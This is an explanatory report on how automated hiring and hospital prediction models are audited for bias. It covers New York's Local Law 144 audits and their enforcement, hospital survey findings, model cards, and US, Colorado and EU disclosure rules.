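In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

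| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Wright and colleagues do not infer that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use an automated tool, or may use one that it considers outside the law's scope. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Some of these employers are complying and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this state of public knowledge *null compliance*.

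The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covers, which is unknown. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covers 20 employers, but only 6% if it covers 300. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and two that use the same model can reach different conclusions. When the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

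The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios they contained, only 9 were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began searching.

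An employer with a bad result can have a financial reason to keep it private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. But they cannot show that this incentive explains the high published ratios, since the tools in their sample might have been better than average.

### What the published audits contain

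Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the rest did not make the source clear. At least one audit used a random number generator to score invented applicants, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither test could have revealed anything about the tool. When audits used historical data, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington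 on tools made by HireVue, a hiring software company, contained identical results, probably because they drew on the same underlying analyses.

Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower share that Wright and colleagues found among individual ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and each audit contains 23 independent ratios, about 42% of audits will include at least one such ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, since many groups are small.

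Missing data on race and sex were a more serious problem, affecting 83% of the audits. The city's worked example shows how much they can matter. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose race is missing for all 250, and consider three possibilities:

| Assumption about the 250 people | Selection rate for Black applicants | Impact ratio |
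|---|---|---|
| All are Black, and the tool selected them all | 420 of 640 (66%) | 1.27 |
| 15% are Black, as among people of known race, and the tool rejected them | 170 of 428 (40%) | 0.77 |
| All are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 170 of 640 (27%) | 0.51 |

(The table keeps the selection rate for white applicants fixed.) Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the audits that reported how many people were missing. Under the most extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead divided the missing people among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule, because both assume that the tool rejected all the missing members of a group. But they show that a published ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 is weak evidence when many people are missing.

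Auditors and vendors often described the results more confidently than this. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version of the audit gave no group sizes. Another firm marked tools as passing even when it lacked data on race or sex for the vast majority of applicants.

The audits also left out basic facts that an employer comparing tools would want. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell from 62% of them which job the employer used the tool for. They found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit each year if the employer still uses the tool. Where they did find one, the lack of a version number made it hard to tell whether a ratio had changed because of a new model or new applicants.

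### What auditors say about vendors, data and independence

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners and other experts about how auditors worked, between July 2023 and January 2024. They had invited 42 people, and some firms that had published audits declined, so the interviews show what problems arise but not how common they are.

The calculation is simple, but the vendor often holds the necessary records and the law does not require the vendor to share them. One auditor described having to be aggressive with vendors and said that "our only adversarial or third party was the vendor". Two others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access to data. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information. Some auditors got around this with an interface or database that gave them only the data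 they needed.

These auditors wanted records of whom the tool had scored or selected, not the model's weights. This supports the experimental finding that data on applicants matter more than internal access for measuring a gap. An auditor could run the model on past applications instead of using the vendor's records, but the vendor would still have to let the auditor use the model, and the law accepts such tests only when historical data are insufficient.

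An auditor with the records may still lack people's race and sex. Some clients had never collected this information because they considered it sensitive, and wrongly believed that bias was impossible without it. The city forbids auditors to infer race or sex, but interviewees said that some inferred them from applicants' names anyway. One client without any data on gender assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the US population is. An auditor cannot calculate a selection rate for women from this assumption without knowing how many of the selected applicants were women.

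Unlike Upstart's monitor, a New York auditor may not infer applicants' race. When that information is missing, the auditor must exclude those applicants or use other data. Excluding them can distort the measured gap, just as inferring their race can.

Auditors also disagreed about what independence requires. The rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the city does not approve or accredit auditors. Interviewees reported that some employers had another department of their own company do the audit, which the rules appear to prohibit. Many auditors audited companies they already knew, and several sold other services alongside the audit, such as advice on reducing bias.

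Some interviewees thought, like Cathy O'Neil, that an auditor should only assess the tool. Others said that working closely with a client had improved its data, which made a better audit possible. Two considered advisory work more lucrative than the audit, which gives a firm a reason to keep the client happy. Auditors can easily do that through their choice of data. One interviewee said that the city offers almost no guidance on sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could pick rows that gave excellent results.

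### Enforcement by the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in the bias audits published by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Because all 32 companies had published something, the comparison does not show how many employers wrongly published nothing.

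Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, performs these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were real violations, and the city declined to investigate all of them fully.

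The department relied mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested this system by calling the city's 311 line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Operators sent many callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period. Violations could still have been common, because applicants seldom know whether a tool screened them or whether the law covers it.

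In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, had already told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous administration had provided no new resources for the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) described an approach that put education first. However, the Comptroller found that the department had made little use of the technical experts available to it in another city office.

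In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread violations and cited a lack of resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Timko and Schmidt report that the department refused to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

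The department has since gained more capacity. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), Levine told the City Council in May that the department had 409 staff and authority for 561, the most in its history. He listed many recent enforcement actions, on matters such as delivery workers' pay and hidden fees, but identified none as being under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

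The law firm WilmerHale expects more investigations. Its *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a new research and analytics division at the department and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. So far, this is better evidence that the city could enforce the law than that it is doing so.

### Checks at US hospitals

Hospitals use predictive models to identify high-risk patients, among other purposes. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models. Among the hospitals that used them, 79% got models from their records vendor, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

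The survey improves on the New York studies by including hospitals that built their own models. Wright and colleagues could not confirm that any employer had built its own hiring tool. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to report local checks if they had self-developed models, had high operating margins, or belonged to a larger health system.

At least 17% of users must have checked accuracy but not bias, since that is the difference between the two figures. These hospitals could already compare a model's predictions with what happened to their patients. To check for bias, they could have made the same comparison separately for women and men, or for Black and white patients, without the vendor's weights or training data. Some, though, may have had too few patients in a group or poor records of race.

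But hospitals reported these percentages themselves, and a reported check may not have been a good one. For example, a hospital that tested only how well the health-risk model studied by Obermeyer and colleagues predicted costs would have missed its bias. The figures are also three years old, and practice may have changed considerably since. Hospitals answered before federal rules took effect on how records vendors document their models.

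### Why deployers may not check

Poor access to models may be one reason for the low figures. In the New York interviews, auditors described vendors who withheld data, which supports this explanation. However, some hospitals checked their models for accuracy but not for bias, which is evidence that poor access is not the whole explanation. Hospitals that checked for neither may have lacked access, because a records system might display a risk score without letting the hospital export past scores for analysis.

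Better access to the models or a larger supply of skilled staff could equally well explain why hospitals that build models check them more often. A hospital that can build a model employs people who know how to test one, and they could test a bought model too. Suppose that 70% of hospitals with data scientists check their models and 30% of the others do, whatever access they have. If 80% of the hospitals that build models have data scientists, but only 20% of those that just buy them do, then 62% of the builders and 38% of the buyers would check their models, even though access made no difference. The survey also compares hospitals, not individual models. A hospital that built one model and bought five may have checked only the one it built.

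The effect of money is hard to separate from that of staff, because richer hospitals can hire more analysts. The association with operating margins suggests that money matters. So does a remark from an auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues, who said the first hurdle was often a client asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. But hospitals with high margins may also differ in size, records vendor, or how much their managers focus on risk, and a survey taken at one time cannot show that giving a hospital more money would lead it to check.

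The effect of legal pressure is hard to study even in New York, where the law required audits that few employers had published before. The rate of compliance is unknown, and the law created conflicting incentives, since employers could be fined for not publishing an audit, but publishing one with a low ratio could help somebody sue them. The employer that avoided using its tools in New York was clearly responding to the law, but not by testing a model. Applicants rarely invoke the law and the city rarely enforces it, so low compliance is poor evidence of what a well-enforced law would do.

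To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change one condition while holding the others fixed. A records vendor could give a randomly chosen half of its hospital clients an easy way to export scores by patient group, then compare how many in each half checked for bias. Researchers could test the effect of staff by offering analysts to some hospitals at random. To test the effect of legal pressure, they could compare the same employers' practices inside and outside New York before and after enforcement tightened. They would need records of which tools each employer used, but the city's law does not make employers submit these to anyone.

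## What vendor documents contain and what the law requires vendors to disclose

Deployers that don't test a model themselves usually have to rely on the provider's documents. Even if they do test it, they can learn things from those documents that querying the model would not reveal.

### What documents can add to a test

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed the best-known format, the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes who built it, what it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The performance figures should include separate results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2021) proposed the *datasheet*, which gives similar information about a dataset, such as why it was collected, whom it covers, how it was labelled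 and what was removed.

Suppose the provider of the CV model supplies both. The datasheet might show that the training CVs came from applicants to software companies, so a hospital chain would know that the model was trained on applicants unlike its own. It might also show that the provider discarded every CV its software could not read. If these came mostly from people educated abroad, the auditor would know to test the model separately on CVs from that group.

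The model card would also state what the model predicts. The health-risk model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased because it predicted cost rather than illness. In a letter to the US health department, the California Department of Justice (2026) described another case, in which the University of California San Francisco had reported bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. The predictions were meant to let clinics book a second patient into the same slot, and low-resourced and marginalized patients were double-booked more often. The model might still pass an accuracy test, because patients who lack transport or can't leave work may miss more appointments. A hospital that knows what the model predicts can ask whether double-booking is a reasonable response.

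An auditor also needs less data if the model card names a group for which the model performs badly. Testing 14 combinations of race and sex at the usual 5% level gives about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm on a perfectly fair model, if the tests are independent. Correcting for this raises the number of people needed to detect a 10-point gap from about 390 per group to about 700. An auditor who already suspects one combination can test it alone, which requires only about 390 people per group.

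### Why the documents need checking

A provider's figures may not apply to the buyer. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 at one university hospital. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two evaluations used different patients and different definitions of sepsis, so Epic's figures may have been right for the hospitals where it measured them.

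Some vendor claims are false. The California Department of Justice cites a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products.

An employer can check a reported selection rate by running the CV model on its own applicants, although a different result might only mean that its applicants differ from those the provider tested on. It has no similar way to check where the training CVs came from, or whether the provider tested ten versions and reported only the best result. Cryptographic certificates could prove some of these claims, but they are still at the research stage. If a model card lists no weak groups, the provider may have tested many groups and found no problem, or it may never have looked for one.

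### How complete the documents are

*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of model cards, and covers those on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only about 17% had a section on limitations and 15% on evaluation. An auditor would therefore often have learned something about how a model was made but nothing about where it fails. The cards are now several years old, and many describe free models from hobbyists and researchers, who have no customers to satisfy.

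Large companies do not necessarily disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

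This also limits what smaller vendors can document. A company that builds its CV tool on someone else's language model can describe the data it added, but it cannot write a datasheet for the text the base model was trained on.

In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined what documents reveal about bias in four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Their questions included what each model predicts, whom the training data represent and how hospitals use the result. They judged that two simple published scores, LACE and HOSPITAL, had the greatest potential to introduce bias, and that a third model, HATRIX, raised the fewest concerns. The Johns Hopkins ACG model, a commercial product, had the most unanswered questions.

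The researchers could see more possible problems in LACE than in ACG partly because more information about LACE was public, so the difference does not show that LACE is less fair. Buyers who compare models by counting known problems will tend to favour the provider that discloses least. They can avoid this by treating an unanswered question as a possible problem until the provider answers it.

### What the law requires

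The main disclosure duties, as of early December 2026, are these:

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health records rule (HTI-1) | Developers of certified records software | Users of the software | 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply | Until 28 December 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers of tools that materially influence important decisions | Deployers | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions | From 1 January 2027 |
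| EU AI Act, instructions for use | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | From 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Providers of high-risk systems | Authorities | Origin and labelling of the data, test methods and results | From 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |

### The US health records label, and its removal

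The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for electronic health records. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the certification programme voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule added a disclosure requirement for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these tools, which covers any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions, whatever its risk.

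Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a health-technology blog, lists among them who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performs. The attributes also include how the developer tried to make the tool fair and the results of its fairness tests. A developer with no fairness results from outside data could say that they were unavailable, but a hospital would then know that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere.

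This requirement is about to end. In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, including the one on predictive tools. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But it still removes all the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Nearly all of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

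The California Department of Justice, which opposed the change, lists four reasons that ONC gave in its proposal:

- Most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, and there was no public evidence that anyone had looked at it.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies working in healthcare did not face the same requirement, so oversight was inconsistent.
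- Removing the burden would promote innovation.

California responded to the first reason by saying that providers had told its investigators that understandable information from vendors was important. It also cited a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. But the respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI, and people who consider information important may still never read it.

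According to Nonalgorithmic, most public comments on the proposal opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not clinicians treating patients. This answers ONC's point about clinicians well, since a doctor would not do a pre-deployment fairness check during an appointment. But the argument doesn't establish how many purchasing teams used the label. The hospital survey in which 44% of users of predictive models had checked for bias dates from 2023, before the requirement took effect, so it cannot show whether the label led to more checks.

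ONC's third reason is a real problem with the label, because a hospital could receive 31 facts about a tool from its records vendor and none about a similar tool from another company. Extending the requirement to other companies would also have solved this, though ONC may have lacked the authority to do so through a certification programme.

California had been looking into how hospitals handle these models since August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but reported no internal test of whether this reduced or increased bias. The letter doesn't include the number of hospitals that gave each answer.

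Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic suggests making the 31 attributes a condition of purchase and of every update. A large hospital system could probably insist on this, but a small one may have only one realistic records vendor. Before HTI-5, the small hospital received the information without negotiating.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the developer must give the deployer documents that explain what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how people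 should use it and review its output. A May 2026 version of the bill also required developers to notify deployers of material updates, which would help when a model changes after a check.

These duties give an auditor useful leads but do not guarantee test results. "CVs and past hiring decisions" might be enough to describe a category of training data, but it would not tell the employer which companies the CVs came from. The duty to disclose known limitations covers only what the developer knows, so a developer that never compared results for women and men has no known gap to report. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that developers can protect trade secrets when they supply the information.

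Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed three duties that its replacement drops, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*: assessing the impact of AI systems, adopting a risk management policy, and reporting known or foreseeable risks of discrimination to the attorney general. An impact assessment would have given somebody a reason to measure a fairness gap.

However, Colorado's new law covers more tools than New York's Local Law 144. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If an employer gave the CV model's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, Colorado's law would probably apply, but New York's would not.

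According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the deployer also has 30 days after an adverse decision to tell the applicant what role the tool played and how to request more information, including the tool's name, version number and developer. Researchers who collected New York's bias audits often could not tell whether two audits covered the same version of a tool. Version numbers would make such comparisons easier, but an applicant sees only one decision and can't calculate a selection rate from it.

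Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The office published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on them on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, submitted *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) for the hearing. It wrote that final rules would not appear until shortly before the law takes effect, and it asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published. The office had offered only a statement that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. EPIC, a privacy organization, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

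*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement of the 2024 law was suspended after the AI company xAI challenged it in court, but it is unclear whether the suspension also covers the replacement law. Deployers can therefore expect documents from January, but probably little early enforcement against developers that supply poor ones.

### The European Union

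The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies tools that filter job applications as high-risk and requires their providers to write two sets of documents. The instructions for use, which go to the deployer, must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. The technical documentation is fuller and covers where the data came from, how people labelled it, and how the provider tested for potentially discriminatory impacts. The provider must keep this documentation for the authorities but does not have to show it to the deployer.

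An employer that buys a CV model would therefore get less from the provider than a regulator could, and might get less than the provider gets from its own suppliers. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, though most free and open-source components are exempt. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to give documentation to companies that build on their models. The Act does not give the final deployer a similar right to technical access.

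The Act also addresses missing data on protected attributes. EU privacy law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as race, health and religion, a category that excludes sex and age. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and when other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them to anyone else. A provider could measure the gap between ethnic groups and report it, but could not send the underlying records to an employer that wanted to repeat the calculation.

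As adopted, this permission did not cover deployers, so an employer that wanted to test a bought model by race needed another legal basis. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would extend the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. This would remove one of a buyer's legal disadvantages, but the employer would still have to persuade applicants to disclose their race.

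The Omnibus also delays the start of the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a European employer depends mostly on its contract with the provider, as an American one does.

### Duties without evidence

Laws against discrimination usually apply to the organization that makes the decision, whether or not it built the model. The end of the US health records label worsens this mismatch between who is responsible and who built the model. One of ONC's reasons for removing the label was that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools in records software fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination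 rule to cover them.

That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other attributes as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A hospital can try to detect whether a tool uses these attributes by changing one at a time, but asking the vendor is much easier. From 28 December, the certification programme will no longer require the vendor to supply this information, though the hospital's duty will remain.

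California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, create a similar problem. They cover only tools that decide without real human involvement, so they would apply if an employer automatically rejected everyone the CV model did not recommend. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. One exception covers tools used only to assess ability for a hiring decision, provided they do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception needs evidence that the model does not discriminate, and the provider may hold most of that evidence.

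Bank regulators addressed this problem long before most others. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to hold bought models to the same principles as their own and to ask vendors for evidence about each model's design, intended use and test results. The regulators accepted that a vendor might not reveal its code, and in that case expected the bank to rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparing the results with another model's. They also expected banks to check the model against outcomes among their own customers and to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it.

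An employer could follow the same steps with the CV model, but no supervisor checks whether it does. Bank examiners ask banks to show this work, so a vendor that refuses to cooperate risks losing most of its customers at once. The guidance was also mainly about models that lose money or misstate risk, and a model can predict defaults accurately while treating two groups differently.

Courts can compel disclosure when a contract doesn't. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its hiring platform. Workday argued that the employers, not Workday, make hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting or advancing applicants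 to it. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

Plaintiffs whose case gets this far can use *discovery*, in which a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, data and test results. Discovery can provide more outside-the-box access than any of the disclosure laws above. But it comes years after deployment, and courts often restrict who may see confidential material, so an employer considering the same software might learn little from it.

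Shared liability could have a larger effect before deployment, because providers have more reason to test their models if they can be liable for what those models do. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that Colorado's new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, but the developer is liable only when the deployer used the tool as intended. The law also voids contract terms that would make one party cover liability for the other's discrimination. A provider can reduce its liability by keeping the list of intended uses short, so an employer should read that list carefully.

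### Why providers withhold information

Providers who withhold information most often say it is a trade secret. In California's inquiry, hospitals reported that vendors often withheld important information by claiming it was proprietary, and auditors in New York had the same experience. The concern is reasonable for some information. A competitor with the CV model's weights could copy the product, and a list of its features and training sources would make it easier to build a similar one. But a table of selection rates by sex and race reveals almost nothing about how the model works.

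Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding training data. The people whose CVs trained the model gave them to other employers, perhaps years ago, and did not agree to let every potential customer read them. Providers may also have promised those employers confidentiality. Again, this mainly justifies withholding individual records. Summary figures raise privacy problems only for very small groups, where a selection rate of zero out of three, for example, would reveal what happened to each person.

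Providers also cite security. Applicants who knew which words raised their scores could add them to their CVs, and a model's weights are more likely to leak if many auditors have access to them. These risks are small for a document that describes what the model predicts and whom its training data covered.

A fourth reason, which providers have less incentive to state, is that a bad result can help somebody sue. The other three don't explain why a provider would refuse to release a gap between two large groups. Even so, a refusal is only weak evidence of a bad result, because the provider may never have measured the gap, or its lawyers may advise against publishing any figures.

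The audits of pymetrics and Upstart show that vendors can give auditors deeper access and still protect confidential information if an agreement limits what the auditors may examine or publish. But neither arrangement would be practical for every customer, since pymetrics could hardly have hosted a separate investigation for each of its 156 clients.

An independent assessor could examine the provider's data and code once and report to all its customers. Brundage and colleagues proposed such a system for the largest AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors have limited access and rely substantially on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could detect deliberate deception. A customer who knew the level could see how far the auditor had verified the provider's claims, which is not clear from a statement that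 a tool "passed an audit". But the proposal concerns safety and security, and an assessor for hiring tools would need different tests.

The Coalition for Health AI offers its own model cards as a voluntary alternative to the federal label, and introduced them in 36 health systems, according to the California Department of Justice. A shared format makes products easier to compare, and if enough hospitals refuse to buy a tool without a card, vendors have a commercial reason to supply one. Someone still has to check the entries, because a shared format does not make them accurate.

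For the CV model, an assessor could confirm what data trained it, what it predicts and whether the provider's tests were sound. The employer would still have to measure the impact ratio among its own applicants.
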